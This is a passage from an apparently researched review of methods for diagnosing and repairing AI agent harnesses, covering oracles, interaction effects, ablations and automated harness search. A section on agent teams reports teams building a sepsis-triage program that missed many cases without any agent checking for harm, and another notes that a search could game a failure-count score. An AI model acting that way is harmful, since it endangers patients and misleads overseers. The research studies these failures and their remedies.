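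Giving the agent the correct plan reveals even more of the answer, because knowing the right sequence of calls solves most of the task. The resulting gain is how much the agent would improve with a planner that was always right before asking the customer anything, which no real planner could be.

An oracle can also understate what a perfect part would achieve. Barres and colleagues wrote a second policy document with step-by-step procedures. It slightly helped agents in the normal and no-user modes, but it hurt agents that already had the plan. The researchers suspect that the extra instructions confused the agents.

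Sierra used an oracle for document search in the banking domain of *𝜏-knowledge*, where agents must find the bank's rules, and even the names of some tools, in about 700 documents. In the paper that introduced the domain, the best score with ordinary search was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2. When agents got the required documents directly, the best score was 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5. The 14-point difference reflects a change of model as well as better search, so it doesn't show how much either model would gain from perfect search. But even with perfect search, the best of these agents failed about six tasks in ten, so better search alone would not have been enough.

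This oracle also leaks information. A task needs 18.6 documents on average, and an agent that receives exactly those documents learns which rules matter and which tools to look for. A real search tool would return those documents only if the agent searched with the right queries.

Oracles can also separate two stages of the same part. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, tested six systems that turn past conversations into summaries, facts or linked notes. When such a system leads to a wrong answer, it may have lost the relevant fact while writing its notes, or kept the fact but failed to find it. To tell which, Zhou and colleagues bypassed the search and supplied the relevant notes directly. If the answer is then right, the search was at fault, and if it is still wrong, the notes probably lack the fact. They found some systems with each problem,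 and fixing the two problems requires changes to different code.

Their comparison with plain search over the original conversations shows how swapping one component can change the conclusion. On one set of questions, plain search led to correct answers 63.2% of the time with a small embedding model and 78.0% with a stronger one. The best of the six memory systems scored 64.0%. A developer who had tried only the small embedding model would have thought this memory system was at least as good as plain search. On a second set of questions, the two embedding models gave nearly identical results (56.2% and 56.0%), so the effect of the swap depends on the tasks.

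### When model and harness effects don't add up

Swaps raise a further difficulty, because the value of a harness can depend on the model inside it. Suppose a developer tests two models in two harnesses:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Gain from harness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| Model 2 | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Gain from model 2 | 10 points | 25 points | |

Model 2 is worth 10 points in one harness and 25 in the other. Harness 2 is worth 5 points with one model and 20 with the other. If the effects simply added up, model 2 in harness 2 would score 40 + 10 + 5 = 55%. It scores 70%, and the extra 15 points are the interaction:

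70 − 50 − 45 + 40 = 15

Perhaps harness 2 lets the agent check its own work, but only model 2 is good enough to spot its mistakes. A developer who starts with model 1 in harness 1 and tries one change at a time would gain 10 points from switching to model 2 and 5 from switching to harness 2. If harness 2 costs more to run, the developer might decide that 5 points don't justify the expense and never try the best combination, model 2 in harness 2.

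Averaging gives an effect of 17.5 points for the model and 12.5 for the harness. These are the Shapley values from the previous section, and they fairly divide the credit for the total gain of 30 points. But no swap in the table gains 17.5 or 12.5 points, so these values are of little use for deciding what to do next.

Interactions are also hard to measure, because the estimate combines the noise of four scores. With 100 independent tasks for each combination, the margin of error on the 15-point interaction would be about 19 points. The developer would need roughly 330 tasks per combination to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of that size. Using the same tasks for all four combinations usually helps, because differences in task difficulty then largely cancel out.

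Variance decomposition extends the calculation to larger grids. It writes the score of model m in harness h as

yₘₕ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ

where μ is the overall average, αₘ is how far the model's average lies above or below μ, βₕ is the same for the harness, and γₘₕ is whatever remains. Squaring each term and adding up the squares over all cells gives its share of the total variance.

In the example, μ is 51.25. The model term is plus or minus 8.75, the harness term plus or minus 6.25 and the interaction term plus or minus 3.75. The shares are therefore 59% for the model, 30% for the harness and 11% for the interaction. Although the interaction has the smallest share, it makes switching to harness 2 gain 20 points with one model and only 5 with the other.

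### Measured shares

*DeltaScience* (2026) tested 11 combinations of model and harness on 65 research tasks, such as reconstructing the plasma boundary in a fusion reactor. Each combination attempted each task five times, for 3,575 runs in all. Differences between tasks accounted for 52.3% of the variance in scores, and differences between combinations for 15.9%. The remaining 31.8% includes chance and the tendency of particular combinations to do well on particular tasks.

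The 15.9% can't be divided between models and harnesses because most harnesses ran only one model. GPT-6.2 Astra in the Codex harness came first with 61.3 points out of 100. Codex ran only GPT-6.2 models, and no other harness ran them, so nobody can tell from these results how much of the lead is due to Codex.

*DeltaScience* includes a few controlled swaps. Moving the model HY4 from the CodeBuddy harness to the DSH harness raised its score from 27.3 to 38.3, a gain of 11.0 points (95% interval 6.7 to 15.4). Switching models changed the score by 5.1 points within CodeBuddy and 6.0 points within DSH. Timeouts don't fully explain the harness gain, since DSH still led by 8.6 points excluding runs that timed out. The gain also appeared in all four types of task. But this is a single harness swap, and the models compared were fairly similar in strength, so it's weak evidence that harnesses generally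 matter more than models.

The report on *DeltaScience* also gives a "Best-of-11 Oracle" score of 69.6, which takes the best combination's result on each task. This estimates the score from choosing perfectly among existing agents, rather than from perfecting any part of an agent. It's somewhat inflated because the best of 11 results on a task is partly due to luck.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested every combination of five open-weight models and five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

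These percentages aren't comparable with those from *DeltaScience*. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over tasks before dividing up the variance, which removed differences in task difficulty. If *DeltaScience* had done the same, the 52.3% for tasks would have disappeared and its combinations would have accounted for all the remaining variance.

The averages also hide differences between types of task. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for 40% of the variance. On workflows with clinical data, where success was rare, differences between repeated runs of the same combination accounted for 40%, so a developer could easily mistake a lucky run for evidence of a good harness.

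Wang and colleagues got a more useful result by looking at how runs ended. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, the share of runs that produced an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. A developer whose harness does poorly on such tasks should probably look first at why runs end without an answer.

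### The choice of models changes the shares

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the harness often matters more than the model when leading models of similar ability work on long tasks. In one example, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% on a coding benchmark in the same harness. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, to Claude Code raised its score from 45.9% to 55.4%. They recommend testing all models in one disclosed harness or testing every model in every harness.

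*MedicalHarness* mostly suggests the opposite. In all four kinds of task, changing the model affected scores more than changing the harness did. But it tested open-weight models of varying strength, whereas Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to leading models of similar ability.

*Harness-Bench*, by a different team from τ-bench's, makes it possible to check how much this restriction matters. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, once per combination. (Another 26 tasks involved images or other media.) A program checked the finished files and gave partial credit for each completed part of the work. Applying the formula above to the published average scores gives these shares:

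| Models included | Model | Harness | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |

Removing two models from the sample moves the model's share from 51% to 71% and then to 31%. The eight models in the last row have similar average scores, between about 66 and 71, and for them the harness matters almost as much as the model. Zhang and colleagues therefore seem to be roughly right about closely matched models, but the model clearly matters more when the candidates differ widely. Because the shares depend on which models and harnesses are compared, a developer should calculate them for the ones under consideration.

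Part of the last column is noise, because each combination ran only once. If a combination's average score varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, chance would explain about two-thirds of the 41%.

A better test is whether choosing a harness separately for each model helps on new tasks. Yao and colleagues chose harnesses using some tasks and tested the choices on others. Compared with using one harness for all ten models, choosing separately changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. One good harness would therefore be enough for these models for most purposes, unless partly finished work is useless to the customer.

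One interaction between model and harness was much too large to be noise. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in the OpenCode harness and 25.9 in Goose. In the Goose runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that didn't exist, 68 of them to a file-reading tool. OpenCode has such a tool, but in Goose, models have to read text files through the command line, which other models did. Adding a file-reading tool to Goose might recover some of the loss, but it wouldn't solve everything, because Qwen sometimes got access to the files and still left the work unfinished.

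### Removing components

Comparing whole harnesses doesn't show which component makes the difference. In *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) investigated this on NewtonBench, where agents run simulated experiments to discover a physical law. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write a custom harness for each of 292 tasks. They then removed either the controller, which can sequence experiments and manage submissions, or the memory together with the rules for selecting history, and reran the tasks.

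| Model | Score without custom harness | Score with custom harness | Change without controller (95% interval) | Change without memory and history rules (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 55.48% | 68.84% | −13.36 (−18.49 to −8.22) | −2.05 (−7.53 to 3.08) |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 54.11% | 63.70% | −4.79 (−10.27 to 0.68) | −4.11 (−9.25 to 1.03) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.38% | 50.68% | −1.03 (−6.51 to 4.11) | +3.42 (−2.05 to 8.90) |

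Only Gemini's loss without the controller has an interval that excludes zero, but the other intervals don't show that the components are useless. Qwen's true loss without the controller could be as much as 10 points, so deleting the controller on this evidence would be a mistake.

Without the controller, Gemini scored 55.48%, the same as with no custom harness. This doesn't show that the rest of the harness is useless, because GPT-5.6 Sol had written the other components to work alongside a controller, and Qian and colleagues left them unchanged after removing it. For instance, a prompt might still refer to stages that no longer exist. A harness designed without a controller from the start could well do better.

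Removing the controller without adapting the remaining prompts and tools measures how the system would perform if the controller suddenly failed. A developer deciding whether to keep maintaining the controller should first adapt those prompts and tools, with about as much effort as went into the original system, and then compare the adapted system with the original.

The custom harness raised GPT-OSS's score by 11.3 points, but neither ablation clearly lowered it. The benefit may come from components that the ablations left in place, such as instructions or checks before submission. Each removed component may also compensate for the loss of the other. For example, an agent with both a final check and a second attempt after errors might pass 70% of tasks, but 69% without the check, 68% without the second attempt and 50% without either. Removing them only one at a time would wrongly suggest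 that the developer can delete both.

The model can make up for a missing or weak part. In Sierra's banking tests, agents with weaker search often maintained their success rate by searching more, which made customers wait longer. A developer who recorded only the success rate would think that search quality hardly mattered, so an ablation should also track time and cost.

Removing a component that rarely operates can't change much. In the harnesses that Wang and colleagues tested, the automatic summary of older history was used in only 2–5% of runs, so removing it could have changed the overall success rate by at most 5 points. They therefore built a small harness with a tighter input limit. In that harness, removing the summaries lowered the success rate on browser tasks by 39 points for a Qwen model and 17 for GPT-OSS-120B, because most runs overflowed the limit. Because these runs ended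 early, token use also fell by more than half, which could be mistaken for greater efficiency.

A developer also has to decide what replaces the removed component. Wang and colleagues stopped listing all the tools in the prompt and made the agent search for them and call them through a special command. In 95 of 96 calculation runs, the Qwen model found a tool and then tried to call it directly by name, which the harness rejected. The model used three times as many tokens for the same score. This is a good reason to avoid that search interface, but it doesn't show that a prompt must list every tool.

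### How many combinations to test

Testing every combination of components would reveal which ones compensate for each other, but the number of runs grows quickly. The custom harnesses for NewtonBench can have seven kinds of component. Switching each one on or off gives 2⁷ = 128 versions, which would take 37,376 runs on 292 tasks. Removing one component at a time takes only eight versions, including the complete one, and 2,336 runs. Testing every pairing of model and harness has the same problem. *DeltaScience* used ten models and eight harnesses, and running all 80 pairs would have taken 26,000 runs instead of 3,575.

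A fractional factorial design, common in industrial experiments, gives more precise estimates from the same eight versions. It includes each of the seven components in four versions and leaves it out of the other four, in a balanced pattern. Every run then helps to estimate the effect of every component, so the margins of error are about half as large as when removing one component at a time. However, an interaction between two components can look like the effect of a third. Sixteen versions are enough to keep pairwise interactions out of the estimates for single components, although some of those interactions still can't be distinguished from one another.

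For most teams, it is probably simpler to remove one component at a time and then test the few pairs that do similar jobs, such as a final check and a second attempt. The results may not hold for a different model. In Wang and colleagues' small harness, removing the planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on browser tasks by 18 points but left the Qwen model's unchanged. A developer who removed the tool after testing only with Qwen would have to test it again before switching to GPT-OSS.

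## Whether diagnostic detail produces better agents

Diagnosis takes time that a developer could spend trying more changes, so it is worthwhile only if it leads to a better agent than the same effort would have produced without it. The most direct test is to give the same repairer different amounts of information about what went wrong, with the same budget each time.

### Scores, summaries and full traces

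Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, ran this test with a coding agent as the repairer. It rewrote the harness around a model that stayed fixed, in a search that works as follows:

1. The researchers run a few existing harnesses on a set of search tasks and store the code, scores and traces of each one in a folder.
2. The coding agent looks through the folders with ordinary search commands, forms a view of why earlier harnesses failed and writes new ones.
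3. A program runs the new harnesses on the search tasks and stores their results in the same way.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the researchers evaluate the best harnesses. In two of the three domains they studied, they used new tasks for this.

The test of which information mattered used text classification. The model GPT-OSS-120B predicted criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the chemicals needed to make a given molecule. The harness controlled which labelled examples the model received and how they were presented. The full search produced 40 candidate harnesses, two in each of 20 rounds.

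| What the coding agent could read | Median accuracy | Best accuracy | Candidates that beat a prompt without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |

Full traces raised the median by about 15 points, while summaries raised it by 0.3 and came with a lower best score. As a control, Lee and colleagues generated harnesses independently of one another, using the same number of evaluations. These had a median of 34.0% and a best score of 44.2%, so a repairer with only scores or summaries did about as well as one that learned nothing from earlier attempts.

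The coding agent also used past results to separate causes. In a search on command-line tasks, its first two candidates each combined a structural fix with a rewritten prompt, and both did worse than before. The agent identified the shared prompt change as a likely cause and tested the structural fixes without it. It later switched to a safer addition, which became the best candidate of that search.

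The experiment has limits, though. Classifying text is hardly agent work, because the model gives an answer instead of acting over many steps. The experiment used only one solver model and one repairer, Claude Code with Opus 4.6. The candidates in a search also build on one another, so one lucky early discovery can raise the median of all later candidates. Ruling this out would take several searches per condition.

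The accuracies in the table also come from the search tasks, and a repairer that reads those tasks' traces can overfit the harness to them. Some of the improvement carried over to new test items, where the selected harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. But most of that lead came from the criminal-charge items, where it was 16 points ahead. On the chemistry items, it was 2 points behind.

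### The problem for labels

An error label is an even shorter summary. In the run about revenue per store, a repairer who saw only the label "misread tool output" would not know that the agent had read the wrong year's column. With the trace, the repairer could see this and work out a fix, such as repeating the year beside every figure. If whole written summaries add almost nothing, labels may well omit what the repairer needs.

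The experiment doesn't directly support that conclusion, because a language model wrote the summaries and better ones might have helped more. A proper test would give one repairer labels, another the raw traces and a third both, all with the same budget. Nobody seems to have published such a test for agents.

The closest test of this is an ablation in *Building Agent Harnesses for Scientific Curation from Multimodal Sources* (Zhang and Liu, 2026). The paper's harness, Beaver, extracts clinical trial data from papers on Alzheimer's disease in four stages. A coding agent repeatedly picks the stage with the lowest score, tries changes to it and keeps those that help. Beaver also records which passage, table or figure each extracted value came from. These records don't count toward the score, which measures agreement with experts' data on a scale from 0 to 100.

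Without the records, the final score fell from 81.0 to 70.7, although the search used almost as many tokens (722 million instead of 743 million). This suggests that the detail improved the repairs. But having to name a source may also make an agent extract values more carefully even before any repair. The eight papers that guided the repairs were also among the 23 in the final test.

Using labels as a target is riskier than using them as information. In one case study in *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), an automated search redesigned a small team of software agents, and MAST's labeller supplied the score:

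score = 1/(1 + F)

where F is the total number of failure modes it marked. A run with one fatal mistake therefore gets 1/2, while a successful run with three harmless mistakes gets 1/4. A search that may change the number of agents, as one version of this search could, might also raise the score by dropping agents. An agent that works alone can't ignore a colleague's input, but that doesn't make its work any better. Anyone who optimises such a score should at least track the success rate next to it.

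The best argument for labels is that people can't read all the logs. In the largest setting that Lee and colleagues studied, evaluating a single harness could produce 10 million tokens of logs, or about 7.5 million words, which would take 500 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The coding agent didn't read them all either. It used search commands to find relevant files and opened a median of 82 per round. Labels could similarly point a person to the 20 runs worth opening, but this only works if each label links to the steps it is based on and the developer reads those steps.

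### Repairs that began with a diagnosis

Several research teams have used their own diagnoses to repair agents, but an improvement after a repair doesn't show that the diagnosis caused it. Almost any sustained work on a weak system will improve it, so a fair test would compare the repaired agent with one that received equal effort without the diagnosis.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced MAST, reports two changes to ChatDev, a team of agents that plays the roles in a software company. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4 points, and an added verification step raised it by 15.6. If the test had 32 tasks, as these figures suggest, the gains amount to three and five more successes, and either could be luck. The paper also compares ChatDev only before and after each change, so it doesn't show what an engineer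 without MAST would have achieved in the same time. Many engineers would probably have tried adding a check anyway. Cemri and colleagues describe such fixes as inconsistent.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, used diagnosis to correct individual failed runs. Their system, *AgentDebug*, sorts errors by whether they arise in memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. It looks for the error that caused the others and gives the agent feedback about it before another attempt. In the best case, this raised task success by 26%. Some of these runs would probably have succeeded on another attempt without the feedback, so the fair comparison is with an agent that gets the same number of attempts but is told only that it failed.

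Work on training data has come closer to a fair comparison. Zeng and colleagues, whose skill trees find a model's weak areas, also used those weaknesses to choose what training data to collect. This improved the models more than other ways of collecting data did. The alternatives also involved extra training, so extra training alone can't explain the gain. But the models were answering single questions, and it is much easier to write exercises for a weakness such as trigonometry than for a habit of giving up too early.

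### Teams in which nobody checks

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) examined a safety failure in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked single agents, and teams of one manager and eight programmers, to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating just the 27 patients needed to reach 95% brings the average to $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

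Programs built by teams caught a smaller share of cases than programs built by a single agent using the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but 5 or less with two less capable models.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. Having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked with three of the five models but unevenly with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. A safety document written by the manager helped modestly. Combining the safety lead with the document was the only remedy that worked reliably.

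In this case, the researchers found a remedy, the safety lead, before they diagnosed the failure. Its success suggested that responsibility had been shared so widely that no agent acted on it. To check, they had a language model label every trace for whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any noticed the harm, and whether any tried to fix it. They then estimated how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, before and after accounting for those three behaviours.

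| Arrangement | Extra cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The three behaviours account for most of the safety lead's benefit but almost none of the document's benefit. The document probably made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work without making anyone check the work as a whole. That would explain why the two remedies work better together, and the developer couldn't have learned it from the number of cases caught.

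The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the remedies. The model that labelled the traces was given the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. The agents also weren't randomly assigned to test or not, so something else may have led them both to test and to build safer programs. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

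The comparisons were well chosen, however. One of the single agents was also told to take responsibility for safety, so a team that matched it hadn't improved merely because someone had mentioned safety. The reviews and the group chat added coordination without giving anyone responsibility for the whole, so they come close to a control with equal effort but no diagnosis. All five models were versions of Claude, so teams built on other companies' models may need different remedies.

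### Spending the same budget on more attempts

Repairing a harness automatically means running the agent many times, which produces more successes even without repairs. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from *MedicalHarness*'s) measured how much of the gain comes from these extra runs. The study used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version of the command-line benchmark with 28 faulty tasks fixed.

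In the repair method, a debugging agent reads the traces and reports the root cause of each failure. Another agent then rewrites the harness using these reports, which it can check against the raw traces. The table compares five rounds of repair with five attempts in the unchanged harness, averaged over three models. The second column of results shows how each method performs when it can use the benchmark's own tests, either to guide the repairs or to pick out a successful attempt.

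| Method | Without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five attempts, original harness, one selected | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| One attempt, repaired harness | 67.4% | 69.7% |

With the tests available, 79.0% of tasks had at least one success during the five rounds of repair. That is well above 67.6% but below the 82.0% from simply trying five times.

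This comparison is somewhat unfair to repair. A better harness costs money once, while extra attempts cost money on every future task. A real customer's task also rarely comes with a test that picks out the right attempt. It therefore matters more how the repaired harness does on new tasks, which Wang and colleagues also checked. They repaired the harness on 45 tasks, selected the best version on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% both before and after the repairs. With 34 tasks, they could easily have missed a true gain of a few points, but not one as large as those that studies report when they repair and test on the same tasks.

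They suggest that many of the remaining failures came from the model, not the harness. The starting harness offered little more than a command line, which is apparently enough for most tasks these models can solve. If the harness isn't what limits the agent, even an accurate diagnosis won't help a developer who can change only the harness.

Repairs worked much better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. The agent could revise its own memory, skills and tools during a game. With the same limit of 2,000 actions, these revisions raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Memory alone brought less than half the gain for Opus. The rest required skills and tools, such as a tool that compares successive frames of the game. But the agents used each repair in the same game that had prompted it, so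 these results don't show that the repairs would help elsewhere.

Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *BOXBOX*, compared both uses of experience on one benchmark. Their agents had four hours to make real software run faster. On 50 test projects, an agent with an unchanged harness made the software 1.44 times as fast. An agent whose harness had been repaired beforehand on other projects reached only 1.28 times. An agent that could pause, review its own trace, change its harness and continue reached 1.70 times. Lessons from the current project helped, but those from other projects seem to have made the results worse.

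### New abilities or more reliable ones

A repaired harness can raise the success rate in two ways. It can make the agent succeed more often on tasks that it already solved now and then (elicitation), or let it solve tasks that it never solved before (expansion). Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, separated these by running every task up to 128 times. If c of n attempts at a task succeeded, the chance that k attempts picked at random include at least one success is

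1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one success in four attempts, for example, a random pair includes it half of the time (1 − 3/6). The average over all tasks is called pass@k. For k = 1 it is the ordinary success rate, and for large k it approaches the share of tasks that the agent can solve at all.

Kim and colleagues used Lee and colleagues' method to optimise harnesses. On 100 legal cases, this raised the single-attempt accuracy of the small model GPT-OSS-20B by 25 points. Over 64 attempts, the number of cases it solved at least once rose only from 53 to 56, with seven gained and four lost. About 21 of the 25 points came from cases it could already solve. The larger GPT-OSS-120B, in the original harness, scored 16 points lower on a single attempt than GPT-OSS-20B in the optimised harness, but solved 60 cases within 64 attempts.

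Expansion did occur where the harness controlled what the model could find out. One question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness looked up the film and then repeated the original question as its next search, so it never reached the producer's page in 128 attempts. Defects like this are obvious in a trace but can't be seen in a score. The optimised harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the page in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

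On the questions labelled hard in the same set, however, the share solved within 128 attempts rose from 70.7% to 73.2% at best. The percentages fit a group of 41 questions, so the gain is one question. The researchers then repeated the optimisation with more hard questions, as a breakdown by difficulty would suggest. Single-attempt accuracy on hard questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, but the share solved within 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%. A larger model in the original harness reached 78.0%. On hard tasks in AppWorld, the share rose more, from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%, but longer reasoning in the original harness also reached 92.1%.

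Elicitation is still valuable because a customer usually sees only one attempt, so an agent that succeeds every time is worth far more than one that succeeds occasionally. But the difference affects what to try next. If the agent never solves the remaining tasks in dozens of attempts, and the traces show no missing information or broken tool, a developer would probably do better to try a stronger model than to repair the harness again.

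### Repairs that fit only the diagnosed tasks

Choosing the best of many repaired versions makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 40 harnesses all have a true success rate of 50%, and each attempts 130 tasks. If their results are independent, the luckiest will score nearly 60%. This may partly explain why Lee and colleagues' best candidate scored 56.7% on the search tasks while the selected harness scored 48.6% on the test items, though the test items may also have been harder.

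A repair can also rely on an assumption that holds only for the tasks that prompted it. The harness that Kim and colleagues obtained picks a prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. One prompt lets the model give several labels, which suits legal cases because a defendant can face several charges. The same rule picked that prompt for banking questions that each had exactly one right label. When a customer in the United States asked for a new card, the model gave the right label and a second one, and the grader marked the answer wrong.

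On the banking questions and two other new datasets, this harness's solve rate within 64 attempts was 6 to 11 points lower than the original's. On a single attempt, it was slightly higher on two of the three datasets. A reviewer might have caught the problem by reading the code, where the rule is plain to see. This is an advantage of repairing the harness instead of retraining the model.

Other repairs transferred better. On nine new classification datasets, Lee and colleagues' harness averaged 73.1%, against 70.2% for the best hand-designed one. They also used GPT-OSS-20B to optimise a harness that looks up solved problems to help with olympiad mathematics. On 200 new problems, it improved that model by 3.0 points and four other models by about 5 on average, so the gain didn't depend on the model used for optimisation. But ordinary keyword search provided most of the gain, and the optimised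 harness scored only 1.3 points higher.

Their results on Terminal-Bench are harder to interpret. The search and the final test used the same 89 tasks, and the best harness scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for a harness the search started from, a difference of one or two tasks. Lee and colleagues looked for task-specific text in the code, but this check can't detect a rule that looks general but happens to suit these 89 tasks.

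*ProbeAgent* (2026) describes turning the explanation of a failure into new tests. These can show whether a repair is too narrow, which repeating the diagnosed tasks can't. For instance, an agent that analyses data but forgets to export the result as a CSV file may be making the same mistake as one that queries a database but forgets the JSON file. In both cases, the agent completes the computation without delivering the output. If a developer adds the instruction "always save the CSV file", the first task will pass and the second will still fail. A more general instruction to check that every requested file exists before finishing might fix both.

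## A worked design for a diagnostic evaluation

Suppose a furniture shop has a customer-service agent that handles requests by chat. The shop, the agent and their figures are invented, but figures from real evaluations are given with their sources.

The invented evaluation has four environments (orders, billing, account access and warranty claims) with 50 tasks each. The agent attempts each task five times, for a total of 1,000 runs. Before the first run, a program picks 50 tasks at random, 12 or 13 from each environment, and holds them out. The developer sees only the overall score for the 250 runs of these tasks, not the traces. The developer uses the other 150 tasks, with 750 runs, for diagnosis.

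Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. The shop's agent is already in use, so further changes will probably have smaller effects, and the developer needs more tasks to detect them.

### What to log

A failure may not recur when a developer reruns the task. When Luan and colleagues reran failed tasks from the start, the same failure recurred in 68% of executions. Replaying the recorded steps up to a chosen point raised this to 81%. The log therefore has to contain enough information to restore a run as well as explain it.

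| What to log | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Versions and settings of the task, grader, model and harness | Comparing only runs made under the same conditions |
| The starting database and every later change, with step numbers | Restoring a run to any step |
| The exact text sent to the model at each step | Seeing what the agent knew when it acted |
| The model's full reply, with its reasoning where available | Telling a wrong plan from a slip in carrying it out |
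| Each tool call's arguments, output, return code and duration | Telling tool faults from agent mistakes |
| Positions in random number sequences, login tokens and the clock | Making replays match the original |
| Each time a harness component steps in | Finding out whether the component matters |
| Why the run ended, and the result of each grader check | Sorting failures before anyone reads them |

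In *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026), two engineers reviewed 257 reports of failed software runs, and poor handling of tool failures was among the three largest categories. To recognise this problem, a reader needs the order of the calls, what the agent did after a failure, and the return codes, which are easy to leave out.

An evaluation can record each grader check separately without counting every check toward the score. The banking task in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) has one pass-or-fail score and three other measures that don't affect it, such as whether the agent found the right documents. Anthropic's example of a refund task requires certain steps, including an identity check, although its guide warns against grading the path an agent takes. This requirement is consistent with the warning if only the steps that the shop's policy requires affect the score. In the invented evaluation, a run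 fails if the agent skips the identity check, while the number of searches is recorded but not scored.

The developer also records how the harness is set up. Zhang and colleagues propose a seven-layer Harness Card for this. Here is a shortened card for the invented agent.

| Layer | What the card should disclose | Invented agent |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, network access, time and step limits | Copy of the shop's database, no internet, 40 steps |
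| Tools | Tool list, format of calls and errors | 18 tools, raw error messages |
| Context | Size limit, trimming, search, memory | 32,000 tokens, oldest messages dropped first, keyword search |
| Scheduling | Rules for stopping, retrying and delegating | One retry after a tool error |
| Observability | Logs, saved states, whether failures can be audited | Full log, state saved at every step |
| Verification | Output checks, self-checks, tests | A second model reviews every database change |
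| Governance | Permissions, side effects, human approval | Refunds over $200 go to staff |

The card helps with comparing agents and listing components to test, but it describes only settings. A reader can learn from it that the harness drops the oldest messages, but needs the log to see that the harness dropped a customer's order number halfway through a particular run.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows why the card alone can't identify which component matters. With GLM-5.1, their fullest harness scored 9 points more than the middle one (65.5% against 56.5%), but it added self-checks, drift checks, output validation and rollback all at once. They propose measuring how quickly agents recover from errors and how much relevant information stays in the prompt. They note that these measures show only correlations, and that the natural next step is to switch off one layer at a time.

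### Checking the test first

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) also recommends dealing with faults in the environment before studying the agent. These faults can have a very large effect on scores. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, and 95% after fixes to the grader and tasks and a switch to a less restrictive harness. Older benchmarks can have faults too. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of τ-bench, notes that the revised version of τ-bench still contains unsolvable tasks.

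In the invented evaluation, the agent passes 528 of the 750 diagnosis runs (70.4%). The developer makes three checks before labelling any of the 222 failures:

- **Tasks that failed all five times.** There are 18, and the grader is at fault in five, where it rejects correct amounts written without a currency sign. Regrading those 25 stored runs turns 22 into passes.
- **Tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing.** The grader now also requires the agent to tell the customer why it is refusing a request. Ten passes on two tasks become failures.
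- **Runs during a tool outage.** The outage affected 15 runs, all of which failed. The developer repeats all 15, and 10 pass.

This leaves 550 passes and 200 failures, a score of 73.3%. A colleague who won't write any fixes applies the same checks to the held-out tasks, where the corrected score is 180 of 250, or 72%.

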